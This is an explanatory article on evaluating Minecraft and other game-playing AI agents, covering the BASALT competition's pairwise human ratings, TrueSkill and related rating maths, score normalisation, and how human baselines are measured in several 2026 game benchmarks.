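TrueSkill, the rating system that turned the verdicts into scores, estimates each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. The site paired videos to reduce this uncertainty as much as possible, so raters don't spend much time on comparisons with an obvious winner, such as an expert human against an agent that presses keys at random. This pairing also makes an agent's raw share of wins misleading, because an agent that is mostly compared with others of similar skill will win about half of its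 decisive comparisons, however good or bad they all are.

The evaluation took 65 raters 273 hours and cost $14,849, or nearly $5 per valid comparison. It covered 17 players: the top 13 teams, a behavioural cloning baseline, a random agent and the two humans. Raters spent just over five minutes on a comparison, though the organisers had expected fifteen. House comparisons took the longest, averaging just over six minutes. A house episode can last twelve minutes, so raters who received two long ones probably skipped through much of them.

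Later researchers can run a new agent on the same seeds and ask raters to compare its videos with the stored ones, without paying again for comparisons among the old agents. However, BEDD publishes the seeds, so they remain a fair test only if researchers don't train or tune their agents on those worlds.

### The leaderboards of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the organisers used a simpler version of this procedure with a small group of hired contractors. Each contractor watched two agents attempt the same task on the same seed and decided which had done better. Shah and colleagues needed thousands of comparisons to get a reasonably stable ranking. The public leaderboard during the competition was based on far fewer comparisons, and its ranking was completely different from the final one.

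The organisers normalised the scores for each task so that the agents' average was zero, then averaged each agent's scores over the four tasks. KAIROS won with 0.67, followed by obsidian with 0.61 and NotYourRL with 0.55. The fourth team scored 0.05, and the behavioural cloning baseline scored −0.21. Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that another round of evaluation would reorder the top three, but those teams scored well above everyone else.

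KAIROS won because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task. Its average on the other three tasks was slightly below zero. Obsidian did best at finding caves and NotYourRL at making animal pens. On the house task, all eleven scores fell between −0.12 and 0.18. Scores this close could mean that every agent built a good house or that none did. The organisers, who had seen the agents' behaviour, reported that entrants had not made much progress on the task.

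The 2022 leaderboard added two human players and a random agent. These are some of its normalised scores, from the retrospective by Milani and colleagues:

| Player | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
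| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Behavioural cloning | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

The text of the retrospective also gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09. That figure matches neither the 0.73 in the table nor the sum of GoUp's four task scores, which is 2.91. BEDD repeats 0.73, so the table is more reliable than the text here.

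Both humans beat every agent on every task. The weaker human's average is 1.44 above GoUp's, a larger gap than the 1.05 between GoUp and behavioural cloning. These gaps don't translate directly into success rates, so the scores don't mean that GoUp was a third as good as a person. The random agent came last on all four tasks, which is a basic check that the raters were responding to what the players did.

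The three leading teams used different methods. GoUp relied partly on scripts. UniTeam's agent searched the human recordings for the moment most like its own situation and copied what the person did next. The voggite team improved on behavioural cloning by giving more weight to rare but important actions, which helps with the problem of the agent never emptying its bucket. UniTeam beat GoUp at finding caves but was far behind it on waterfalls and houses.

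KAIROS's fall from 0.67 in 2021 to −0.36 in 2022 shows why the two years' scores can't be compared. The 2022 team had several of the same members but used a different method and faced different rivals. The organisers also gave the 2022 entrants VPT (Video PreTraining), an OpenAI model that could already move around and explore Minecraft. An agent could therefore have improved considerably since 2021 and still scored lower because its rivals had improved more. For the same reason, GoUp's 0.73 doesn't show that it was only slightly better than the 2021 winner.

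### Why raters called fewer draws

A draw gives the organisers much less information than a win. Milani and colleagues put the draw rate at 80 percent in 2021, citing that year's retrospective, but the retrospective does not give the figure. In 2022 the rate ranged from 28 to 44 percent depending on the task, and was 37 percent overall (1,135 draws in 3,049 comparisons). At these rates, a thousand comparisons would have produced a winner about 200 times in 2021 and about 630 times in 2022.

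| Task, 2022 | Comparisons | Draws | Draw rate | Decisive verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 201 | 28% | 521 |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 210 | 31% | 472 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 404 | 44% | 510 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 320 | 44% | 411 |

Better agents could explain the fall in draws. Two agents that wander without doing anything relevant are hard to rank, but the 2022 agents could all get around the world and differed in how coherently they acted and whether they placed blocks. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that the change from hired contractors to Mechanical Turk workers as raters could also explain it. The new raters had to justify their verdicts in writing, and the organisers discarded low-quality answers, which may have removed people who clicked "draw" to save effort. The new human and random players probably helped too, because comparisons with them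 are easier to decide.

All of this changed between the two competitions, so the draw rates can't show how much each change contributed. The organisers could have separated the effect of better agents from the effect of different raters by asking the 2022 raters to compare the 2021 videos, but neither retrospective reports such a test.

The differences between tasks in 2022 are easier to interpret, because the same pool of raters judged all four. Raters called more draws on the animal pen and the house, which suggests the agents were harder to tell apart there. The organisers collected extra comparisons on both tasks to make the rankings more stable, but the house still had the fewest decisive verdicts.

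A draw may also mean that both players did the task well, or that neither did anything useful. On the waterfall form, raters had to choose "draw" for the better location if neither player had made a waterfall. To find out why a pair drew, a researcher has to look at the direct questions or read the justification.

### What the detailed questions show

GoUp scored 1.21 on the waterfall task, the highest score of any agent on any task. Only the detailed answers show what it did well. Milani and colleagues found that GoUp created waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players' than the other agents did, but it struggled on every other question, and in particular it chose poor locations and took poor pictures. Rating agents only on whether they created a waterfall would have made GoUp look much closer to a person than it was.

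The answers about caves help locate a fault. GoUp was reasonably good at searching and at heading for places likely to have caves, yet it still had trouble finding one. Milani and colleagues suggest that its cave detector may have been the weak point. An agent that recognised caves perfectly but searched in the wrong places could have received the same overall score of 0.31.

No agent beat the humans on any question. The random agent did badly on almost every question except harm to the village, because an agent that achieves very little also does little damage. The harm question therefore can't measure good behaviour on its own. Milani and colleagues recommend keeping a random agent in future evaluations to check that the answers are sensible.

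Milani and colleagues drew these details from only part of the dataset, the 394 comparisons in which both players came from a group of six: the two humans, GoUp, UniTeam, behavioural cloning and the random agent. Each player had about 33 comparisons per task on average. That is enough to notice a large weakness in GoUp's pictures, but small differences between agents could easily be noise.

The written justifications are harder to turn into numbers. Milani and colleagues used software to classify the tone of these justifications and found that 92 percent were positive when one of the humans took part, compared with 63 percent for the random agent and 65 percent for behavioural cloning. The tone didn't differ significantly between the two agents, although their TrueSkill scores were far apart. Each justification discusses two players, so praise for one can hide the other's failure.

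### Success rates for the same agents

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added success rates on each BASALT task for human players and older agents, including some of the 2022 entrants. It reported the same rates for a new agent called Mirror, which uses one model to generate a video of what should happen next and another to work out which keys and mouse movements would produce it.

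| Task | GoUp | UniTeam | Mirror | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 36% | 64% | 82% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 18% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 91% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

UniTeam finished second in 2022 with an agent that, by this measure, never completed three of the four tasks. Two of those were the animal pen and the house, where it still ranked second among the teams because raters preferred its failed attempts to most other teams' failed attempts. Success rates could not have separated UniTeam from KAIROS or a behavioural cloning agent on those three tasks, since all three agents scored zero.

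GoUp's houses show the opposite problem, which is that success ratings stop distinguishing adequate work from good work once most attempts pass. GoUp's success rate was 91 percent, close to the humans' 100 percent, but its comparison score was 1.11, while the humans scored 2.28 and 2.34. This is probably because its scripts reliably produced something that counted as a house, but raters thought the human players' houses were better.

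On the waterfall task, GoUp came closer to the human rate in the raters' answers but succeeded only 36 percent of the time here. Both results can hold because creating a waterfall is only part of the task. Ryu and colleagues note that GoUp's script could empty the bucket and then freeze once the agent was underwater. Raters could credit such an episode with creating a waterfall, and it could still fail because the agent never took a picture of it.

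These percentages are rough. Every agent's figure in the table is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests one attempt on each of BEDD's eleven seeds. GoUp and Mirror would then each have made four successful waterfalls, and the standard error on 36 percent would be about 15 percentage points. Mirror's lead over UniTeam in finding caves would be only two episodes. The zeros are uncertain too, since an agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time would have nearly a one-in-three chance of failing all eleven attempts.

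The table shows results for the version of Mirror that learned without recorded human key presses or mouse movements. A version that used them succeeded 91 percent of the time on caves and 45 percent on waterfalls. Four other Minecraft agents, published between 2023 and 2025, found caves 36 to 45 percent of the time and failed at everything else. Ryu and colleagues describe Mirror's waterfalls as diverse and similar to those people make, but a success rate doesn't measure whether raters would prefer them to GoUp's.

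Literature searches found no agent from 2024 to 2026 that human raters had compared side by side on the BASALT tasks. The most recent such comparisons they found were from the 2022 competition.

*IDAT* (2024) describes an evaluation in which people worked on Minecraft building tasks with agents from a 2022 competition. Each person played one game with each of two agents, in random order and without knowing which was which, then named the better one and commented on both. This method can show whether an agent is pleasant and reliable to work with, which a recorded video can't fully show. But each comparison requires two live games, and the person may behave differently in the second.

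*MineExplorer* (2026) measures partial completion without comparing agents. Its annotators watched single videos of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 carrying out tasks, and judged which milestones on a list it had completed. They also rated its overall execution, so that the researchers could check their automatic scores against human judgement. An agent that reaches three of five milestones gets credit for those three, and its result can be interpreted without reference to another agent. This suits tasks that divide into clear steps, such as building a pen, adding a gate and bringing in two animals. It would be less useful for deciding which of two finished waterfalls looks better.

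## Turning comparisons into ratings

The 3,049 verdicts from 2022 don't directly give a ranking of the seventeen players, because raters saw some pairs of players often and others hardly at all, and they sometimes contradicted one another. A rating system gives each player a single number, chosen so that the gaps between the numbers fit the wins and losses as well as possible. The BASALT organisers used TrueSkill, which Microsoft uses to match video-game players with opponents of similar skill.

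### How TrueSkill works

TrueSkill treats each player's skill as an unknown number and describes it with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The mean μ is the best estimate of the skill, and the standard deviation σ is the uncertainty of that estimate. The model then makes these assumptions about a comparison between players 1 and 2:

1. In any one episode, a player performs above or below their skill by a random amount. Its standard deviation, β, is the same for everyone.
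2. Player 1 wins if their performance exceeds player 2's by more than a margin ε, and player 2 wins in the opposite case.
3. If the two performances are within ε of each other, the result is a draw.

In BASALT, the random amount has to cover everything that varies between verdicts, including an agent's luck on a particular seed and the rater's taste.

The gap between the two performances also has a normal distribution. Its mean is μ₁ − μ₂. Its variance is the sum of σ₁² and σ₂², for the uncertainty about the skills, and β² twice, for the noise in the two performances. Player 1's chance of winning is the share of this distribution above ε:

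P(1 beats 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂ − ε) / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is below x.

TrueSkill software normally sets β to 25/6, or about 4.17. Shah and colleagues report that σ was typically around 0.7 for a 2021 submission. With these values and no draw margin, the denominator is √(34.72 + 0.49 + 0.49), or 5.98. An agent rated 5 points above another should then win Φ(5/5.98), or about 80 percent of their comparisons. A 1-point lead gives a win rate of 57 percent, and a 10-point lead gives 95 percent.

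Each verdict changes both estimates. If player 1 wins, the changes are:

μ₁ rises by (σ₁²/c) × v, and μ₂ falls by (σ₂²/c) × v

Here c is the denominator in the previous formula. The factor v equals φ(t)/Φ(t), where t is the number inside Φ in that formula and φ is the height of the bell curve at t. An expected result gives a small v, and a surprising one gives a large v. In the example with a 5-point gap, a win for the favourite moves each rating by 0.03 points, while an upset moves each by 0.11.

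Uncertain ratings move much more than settled ones. If a new agent with the default uncertainty (σ) of 25/3 beats an established agent with the same mean and a σ of 0.7, the new agent gains 5.4 points and the established agent loses 0.04. The result also reduces both uncertainties. If two agents' means differ, a draw pulls them towards each other.

*Score-based Bayesian Skill Learning* points out that TrueSkill learns only from wins, losses and draws when there are two players. The size of a victory makes no difference, so a rater who prefers a finished house to a heap of dirt moves the ratings as much as one who narrowly prefers the better of two good houses.

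### Which settings BASALT used

A reader needs β and ε to turn a gap in ratings into a win rate. BEDD refers readers to the 2022 retrospective and the evaluation server's code for details of the procedure. The retrospective explains how the organisers normalised the ratings but doesn't give β or ε.

The typical uncertainty of 0.7 in 2021 is about what TrueSkill's default settings would produce, although other settings could produce it too. By default, TrueSkill adds a little uncertainty before every match so that a rating can follow a player who improves. Eventually each match adds about as much uncertainty as its result removes, and the uncertainty, σ, settles at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, however many comparisons the raters make. If the organisers used the defaults, the software was allowing for changes in skill that could not happen, because the agents were fixed.

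The draw margin has more effect on the gaps between ratings. The default setting is based on equal players drawing 10 percent of the time, while BASALT raters called draws in 37 percent of all comparisons in 2022. With a narrow margin, TrueSkill treats each draw as strong evidence that two agents are nearly equal. If equal agents really drew 37 percent of the time and the software was set to 10 percent, a true gap of 5 points would shrink to about 4. The order of the agents might stay the same, but win rates calculated from the gaps would be wrong.

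### Elo and Bradley–Terry

Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill(TM)*, presented their system as a generalisation of Elo, the system used in chess. Elo gives each player a rating R and no uncertainty. It predicts player A's result against B, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the game, A's rating changes by K × (actual result − expected result), where K is a fixed step size, and B's changes by the same amount in the other direction.

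The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength θ:

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

The Bradley–Terry model uses Elo's curve in different units. Elo updates the ratings one result at a time, whereas an analyst normally fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once, choosing the ratings that make those results most probable.

Suppose two players start at 1500 with K set to 32, and each beats the other once. Elo puts the winner of the second game 3 points ahead despite their identical records, because that player was the underdog by then. Bradley–Terry gives them equal strengths whichever game came first. The order of games also affects TrueSkill ratings when they are updated after every match. With the default starting values and no draw margin, the winner of the second game finishes on 26.5 and the other player on 23.5. The effect gets smaller as the uncertainties shrink,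 and fitting all the comparisons together would remove it.

| | Elo | Bradley–Terry | TrueSkill, updated match by match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | None | Standard errors from the fit | σ for each player |
| Draws | Half a win for each player | None in the basic model; analysts count half-wins or add a draw parameter | A margin, ε |
| Order of results | Matters | Doesn't matter | Matters, especially early on |
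| A player who wins every time | Rating keeps rising | No finite estimate | Finite, because of the starting distribution |

The BASALT organisers, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), suggested in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* that entrants could use the Bradley–Terry formula to simulate human verdicts on Minecraft tasks that had a reward function, with the agent's reward taking the place of strength. In 2022, KAIROS used the same model in the other direction, to learn a reward function from people's preferences between videos.

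The largest collections of pairwise votes are now about chatbots. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* is the open-source software behind one leaderboard based on such votes. One published collection, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, covers 128,287 prompts and 53 models, or about 93 votes per pair of models, and records each vote as 0, ½ or 1. BASALT's seventeen players form 136 pairs and average fewer than six verdicts per pair on each of four tasks. However, BASALT has the advantage of fixed seeds, whereas different pairs of chatbots almost never answer the same prompt. A chatbot's rating therefore depends partly on which prompts its users wrote.

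### Was TrueSkill the right choice?

In BEDD, Milani and colleagues prefer TrueSkill to Elo for two main reasons. TrueSkill can rate more than two players in one match, which might save money by letting a rater compare several videos at once. It also estimates uncertainty, which makes the results easier to interpret and lets a new agent's rating move quickly while the established ratings stay steady.

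BASALT did not use the first advantage, because its raters always saw two videos. The second was useful because the site used the uncertainties to choose informative pairs. The competition rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* required the organisers to keep collecting verdicts until the order of the top 20 teams converged. Quick updates also help a researcher add one new agent to the stored comparisons.

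These are good reasons to choose TrueSkill over Elo, but BEDD doesn't compare TrueSkill with Bradley–Terry, which also provides uncertainties and doesn't depend on the order of the results. For a fixed set of recorded videos, Bradley–Terry with a draw parameter would have been at least as suitable. *Extensions of the TrueSkill™ Rating System* cites research in which TrueSkill predicted chess results better than Elo did. But chess players improve and decline over the years, so this is weak evidence about how the two systems compare on a single batch of videos.

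### Putting four tasks on one scale

The organisers rated the agents separately on each task, then had to combine each agent's four ratings. In the 2021 proposal, they planned to normalise each task's ratings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then average the results. That would stop a task with widely spread ratings from dominating.

But if all the agents perform alike on a task, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large ones. Shah and colleagues therefore changed the formula:

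normalised score = (x − mean) / max(sd, 1)

Here x is an agent's TrueSkill mean, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the agents' ratings on the task. The second part keeps the denominator from falling below 1, however close those ratings are.

This floor decided who won in 2021. A normalised column should have a standard deviation of 1 unless the floor applied. The published house scores have a standard deviation of 0.09, caves 0.55 and animal pens 0.75, so the floor applied to all three. Only the waterfall column has a standard deviation of about 1. Rescaling the other columns to match it shows what the original plan would have produced:

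| Team, 2021 | Published average | Approximate average without the floor |
|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.7 |

Without the floor, KAIROS would have dropped from first to fourth. The floor was still justified, at least for the house task. Scores on that task are TrueSkill points measured from the average, and the best and worst agents are only 0.30 points apart. With the default β and no draws, the best agent would beat the worst 52 percent of the time. The uncertainty in the gap between two agents was about 1 point, more than three times the whole range. Without the floor, this noise would have counted as much as KAIROS's large lead on the waterfall task.

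The floor also has a drawback, because where it applies, tasks with a narrower spread of ratings have less influence on the final average. The house and caves therefore counted for less than waterfalls in 2021. Obsidian would also have won if the organisers had kept the floor for the house and removed it for the other tasks, so the order of the leading teams depended on a reasonable but debatable choice.

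### How the pool changes the score

The mean and standard deviation depend on the pool of rated players. In 2021, each column of scores adds up to roughly zero over the ten teams and the behavioural cloning baseline, so those eleven agents were the pool.

The 2022 paper doesn't say who was in the pool, but the two humans and the random agent almost certainly helped to set the scale. The leaderboard lists fifteen of the seventeen rated players, and each of its columns adds up to between 1.5 and 1.8. If all seventeen were in the pool, the two unlisted teams must have averaged about −0.8 to bring the total to zero, which is plausible for teams that finished below the last one listed, on −0.38. Assuming those two scored alike, each column's standard deviation is then within about 1 percent of 1, as the formula requires. If only the teams had been in the pool, the unlisted pair would have needed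 an average of about 0.65, ahead of UniTeam in second place. The released code would be the proper way to check this.

Including the humans raised the mean and made most teams look worse. Only three of the eleven listed teams have an average above zero, and the team on −0.15 finished fourth. If the pool contained only the thirteen teams, GoUp's average would rise from 0.73 to about 2.1 without any change to its agent or the verdicts, assuming the two unlisted teams scored alike and the floor didn't apply. This may explain the stray figure of 2.09 in the retrospective by Milani and colleagues.

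Pool dependence also makes it impossible to compare an agent's scores across tasks. *Polyrating* (2024) explains that, in general, adding the same constant to every rating on a task leaves the ratings fitting the comparisons equally well. Normalisation fixes the constant by setting each task's average to zero, but this doesn't make the tasks equally hard. GoUp, for example, had similar scores for waterfalls and houses, although Ryu and colleagues found that it completed the house task far more often.

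While the 2022 competition was open, its temporary leaderboard used a scale that didn't depend on the other entrants. According to AIcrowd, the organisers watched one recording of each submission on each task and graded it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a random agent, 2 the baseline and 5 human level. But a single recording is weak evidence, and the organisers didn't use these grades in the final ranking.

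### Why 2.43 is not three times 0.73

Ratios between these scores mean nothing, because zero is only the average of the pool. Celsius also has an arbitrary zero, which is why 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The better human's average of 2.43 is 3.3 times GoUp's 0.73, but if zero were the behavioural cloning baseline, the scores would be 2.75 and 1.05, and the ratio would be 2.6. If zero were the random agent, the scores would be 3.78 and 2.08, and the ratio would be 1.8.

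The gap between two players is more meaningful, but it still has to be converted into a win rate. On the waterfall task, the better human leads GoUp by 1.21 normalised points, which must first be multiplied by the standard deviation of the original ratings. With the default β and no draws, the human would beat GoUp in 66 percent of comparisons if that standard deviation was 2 points, and in 84 percent if it was 5. The gap of 1.70 between their overall averages doesn't correspond to any single win rate, because it combines four tasks with different standard deviations.

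### Preferences that run in a circle

All three rating systems place the players on a single scale. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, they predict that A will beat C by an even wider margin. Human judgments may not follow this pattern, even when every rater is consistent.

Suppose three raters judge waterfalls built by agents A, B and C. One cares most about size and ranks them A, B, C. Another cares about location and ranks them B, C, A. The third looks mainly at the picture and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so giving each agent a single rating cannot match all three majority preferences.

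Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. If they compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry gives the three agents equal strengths and predicts an even chance in each comparison. Uneven pairing is worse. With 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of B with C and only 10 of A with C, the fitted model ranks A above B and B above C. It predicts that A will beat C 74 percent of the time, although raters prefer C in two cases out of three. BASALT deliberately paired agents unevenly, so any cycles in its raters' preferences could have affected the ranking in this way.

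Researchers can look for circles by comparing the predicted and actual results for each pair. But with so few BASALT verdicts per pair, over a third of them draws, this would reveal only the most extreme cases. The detailed questions are more promising because researchers can use them to rate agents separately on each quality. If one agent wins on location and another on the picture, separate ratings can show this difference better than a single overall rating.

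### An agent that wins without completing the task

As UniTeam's second place showed, an agent can rank highly while failing most of its tasks. Even a large lead doesn't rule this out. Suppose no agent in a pool ever makes a waterfall, but one climbs to a good spot while the others walk in circles. If raters prefer the climber 95 percent of the time, its rating will be about 10 points above the rest. An expert who made beautiful waterfalls and beat competent rivals 95 percent of the time would have the same lead.

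The pool needs a player whose ability is known from other evidence, because more comparisons would only measure the same lead more precisely. The two humans in BASALT 2022 filled this role and showed how far the best agent was from expert play, but they didn't mark where an attempt becomes a success. A recording that only just meets the task's requirements could mark that point. An agent that usually lost to it would probably be failing the task, whatever its rank among the other agents.

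## Measuring human players on the same tasks

A human baseline depends on who plays, how much they practise and how many people attempt each task. It also depends on whether the players have the same starting point, controls, view and time as the agent, and on which of their scores researchers report. If the two experts on the BASALT 2022 leaderboard had been beginners, they would probably have scored lower, and the same agents would have looked closer to human performance.

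These choices vary widely across three game benchmarks from 2026. Programs score all three, so none needs human raters, but each still needs human players for comparison. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents and two computer science postgraduates on 170 tasks in 34 browser games. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write simplified versions of 100 popular games, then recruited 106 players through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goals. It scores agents by how many actions they need compared with people playing for the first time.

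| Evaluation | Human players | Experience | People per task | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASALT 2022 | Co-authors of BEDD | Expert | 2 | A separate rating for each |
| STS | DeepMind's annotators, plus experts | Mixed | Not reported | Average of the annotators |
| GameWorld | Computer science postgraduates | One novice, one practised | 2 | A separate score for each |
| AI GameStore | Prolific recruits | One attempt at each game | About 11 | Median for each game |
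| ARC-AGI-3 | Members of the public | First attempt | 10 | Upper median of those who finished |

### Who plays and how much they practise

GameWorld shows most clearly how much the choice of player can matter. One student, who had never seen the games or tasks, succeeded at 94 tasks (55.3 percent). The other had studied the rules of every game and practised the controls beforehand, and succeeded at 131 (77.1 percent). The gap was 17 percentage points in puzzle games and 25 in platform games, where the player has to time jumps precisely.

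Practice probably explains much of this difference, but one person in each role isn't enough to show it. The practised student may already have been better at video games. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test several people before and after practice, ideally on different tasks of the same kind, so that nobody benefits from remembering a particular level.

Ouyang and colleagues' best agent completed 21.2 percent of the tasks, far fewer than either student, so when they published their results, it hardly mattered which student the agent was compared with. The choice matters more once an agent scores between the two students.

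BASALT held agents to a higher standard by comparing them with two experts. Both were co-authors of BEDD and probably knew better than an ordinary player what the raters would look for, so they are a good reference for expert play but a poor one for typical play. Even so, the ratings they received for finding caves differed by 0.58 in the table that Milani and colleagues published, more than twice the gap between UniTeam and GoUp, the two best agents on that task.

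The same two people may also have produced the human success rates that Ryu and colleagues published in 2026. Those rates were 95 or 100 percent on each task, which is consistent with two players on eleven seeds, since 21 successes in 22 episodes is 95 percent. If the rates do come from those two people, the two sets of human results are different measurements of the same recordings, and their agreement isn't independent evidence about how well people play.

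ARC-AGI-3 takes the opposite approach and tests people who have never seen the game. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), who later ran their own agent on all three benchmarks, describe the procedure in *VISTA*. The 486 participants were members of the public who needed no special training or skills. Ten people tried each game without instructions, in 90-minute sessions with a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30.

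Scoring people on their first attempt suits ARC-AGI-3 because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a player works out an unfamiliar game. It would suit BASALT less well, because someone who has never played Minecraft has to learn how to place a block before they can build a house. Their score would reflect both that learning and their ability to design a house.

### Average, median or best

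Once several people have played, researchers need to reduce their results to one number. Suppose five people score 10, 12, 15, 20 and 200 points in a game. The median is 15 and the mean is about 51. An agent that scores 30 beats the median and four of the five players, but falls below the mean. The best player's score is a harder target than either average, and it tends to rise as researchers test more people, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional.

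Ying and colleagues' abstract compares the models with the "human average score", but their formula divides by the median, which one outstanding player can't move far. Each of the 106 participants played ten randomly assigned games, making 1,060 attempts at 100 games, so the median for any one game comes from only about eleven people.

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, so a lower number is better. It records three human reference points:

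- the optimal playthrough, an estimate of the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game
- the best first run, which combines the fewest actions that anyone needed on each level
- the human baseline, which is the upper median among first-time players who completed the level

The upper median is the larger of the two middle values when there is an even number of players. A larger value means more actions, so using the upper median slightly favours the agent.

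The benchmark turns the baseline into a score for each level:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25, and one that never finishes the level scores zero.

Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions. The baseline is the upper median, 50. An agent that needs 40 actions beats that baseline and gets the maximum score of 1.15. If the baseline were the best player's 30 actions, the same agent would score 0.56.

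This example also shows that the baseline is higher than the average person's score. Under the benchmark's own formula, the four people who finished would score 1.15, 1.15, 1.00 and 0.69. The other six would score zero, as an agent that failed would, so the ten people would average 0.40. The baseline leaves out players who didn't finish, while an agent's failures lower its score. A score of 1 therefore means that an agent is as efficient as a typical person who solved the level.

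The organisers included a game if at least two people independently completed all its levels. This shows that people can solve every included game, but up to eight of the ten testers may have failed to finish a given game.

### Giving people and agents the same test

BASALT's experts played on the same seeds as the agents. Each task had only eleven seeds, so two or three lucky starting points could otherwise have noticeably changed the result.

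A person who plays the same seed twice may remember where the cave is, so their second attempt measures memory as well as searching. In ARC-AGI-3, the difference between the optimal playthrough and the best first run estimates how many actions even the most efficient players spend exploring and learning. To measure how well people search, researchers should let them practise the controls in other worlds and use each test seed only once per person.

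People and agents rarely have the same view or the same time to think. In AI GameStore, people saw 60 frames per second and played for 120 seconds without a break. The models received five images for each second of play, and the game paused every second while they chose their next actions. Many models took at least 20 minutes to play two minutes of the game.

GameWorld also pauses the game while a model generates its next action. Its two student players had the same limit as the agents, 100 mouse clicks or key presses per task. This limit sensibly stops either side from winning through endless attempts, but it doesn't equalise time pressure. If the game kept running while the students decided what to do, they had to react in real time and the agents did not.

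VISTA makes the difference in view much larger. It stores every image the game produces and lets the model retrieve any of them, enlarge part of one or read the exact colours of its pixels. Han and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, where it scored 70 out of 100 with notes but no stored images. Stored images and the ability to inspect them raised the score to 94, and exact pixel values raised it to 99. They also allowed the model up to 48 hours per game, compared with 30 minutes for the human testers.

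With VISTA, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed all 25 games in 7,302 actions, 57 percent fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. This is strong evidence that the complete system can solve these games in few actions. It is weaker evidence that the model learns a new game more efficiently than a person does, because a person at an ordinary screen has to rely on memory and has much less time. The human testers were also certainly playing for the first time, while Han and colleagues point out that the models came out after the public games, which may have been in their training data.

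Equal time limits don't guarantee a fair comparison, as SIMA 2's three-second tasks showed. Its researchers reported human scores both with and without the limit, which at least shows how much the limit affected those scores.

### Why people failed the Playhouse tests

In DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite, the average human annotator succeeded about 73 percent of the time. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that experts can get close to 100 percent, but doesn't show the data. The researchers wrote that their agents appeared to have reached the average annotator's level. They also investigated why people did so much worse than expected on tasks such as lifting a toy.

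They reviewed a random sample of 100 human episodes that raters had marked as failures. They traced 59 to the player and 41 to the rating:

| Source | Reason for the failure | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Made no attempt | 25 |
| Player | Was imprecise, through clumsiness or inattention | 19 |
| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
| Player | Couldn't control the avatar | 2 |
| Rating | Rater was strict about what counted as complete | 15 |
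| Rating | The player's answer was ambiguous | 15 |
| Rating | Rater marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

Among the players who failed, the largest group did nothing. Others didn't rotate an object fully, or they put one object on top of another without balancing it. Some scenarios had tight deadlines, so a player who didn't start at once might not have had time to find the object and finish the task.

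The ambiguous cases mostly involved colours, such as shades of pink or off-white, or the number of objects in a room where some were hidden. Strict raters sometimes failed a player for typing an unnecessary message. They might also reject a row of potted plants because the plants were lying on their sides.

The review makes it possible to estimate how much each problem lowered the human score. If people fail 27 percent of attempts and a quarter of those failures are empty, then about 7 percent of all human attempts are empty. Leaving them out raises the success rate from 73 to about 78 percent. Also counting the raters' outright mistakes as successes would raise it to about 81 percent. Counting every rating problem as a success would bring it to about 90 percent, but that is too generous, because some of the ambiguous or strictly judged attempts may have failed. The review covered only failures,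 so these estimates don't account for attempts that raters wrongly passed.

Not all of these corrections affect the comparison with agents. Human raters also judged the agents' episodes and could be just as strict or careless with them, so raising only the human score to 90 percent would exaggerate the gap. Empty attempts are different because people can clearly lift a toy duck, so a person who doesn't try probably wasn't paying attention, whereas an agent that stands still has usually failed to work out what to do.

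An agent that scored 73 percent would match the annotators' recorded average. But it would be about 5 points behind the same people on the attempts they actually made, and more than 20 points behind the experts. The claim that agents had reached average annotator performance accurately describes the scores, but it doesn't show that agents could do the tasks as well as the average person.

Researchers can reasonably keep the empty attempts if an organisation wants to know whether an agent could replace paid workers under the same conditions, because lapses of attention are part of how those workers perform. But for a claim about ability, researchers should either exclude empty attempts or use players who have a reason to try.

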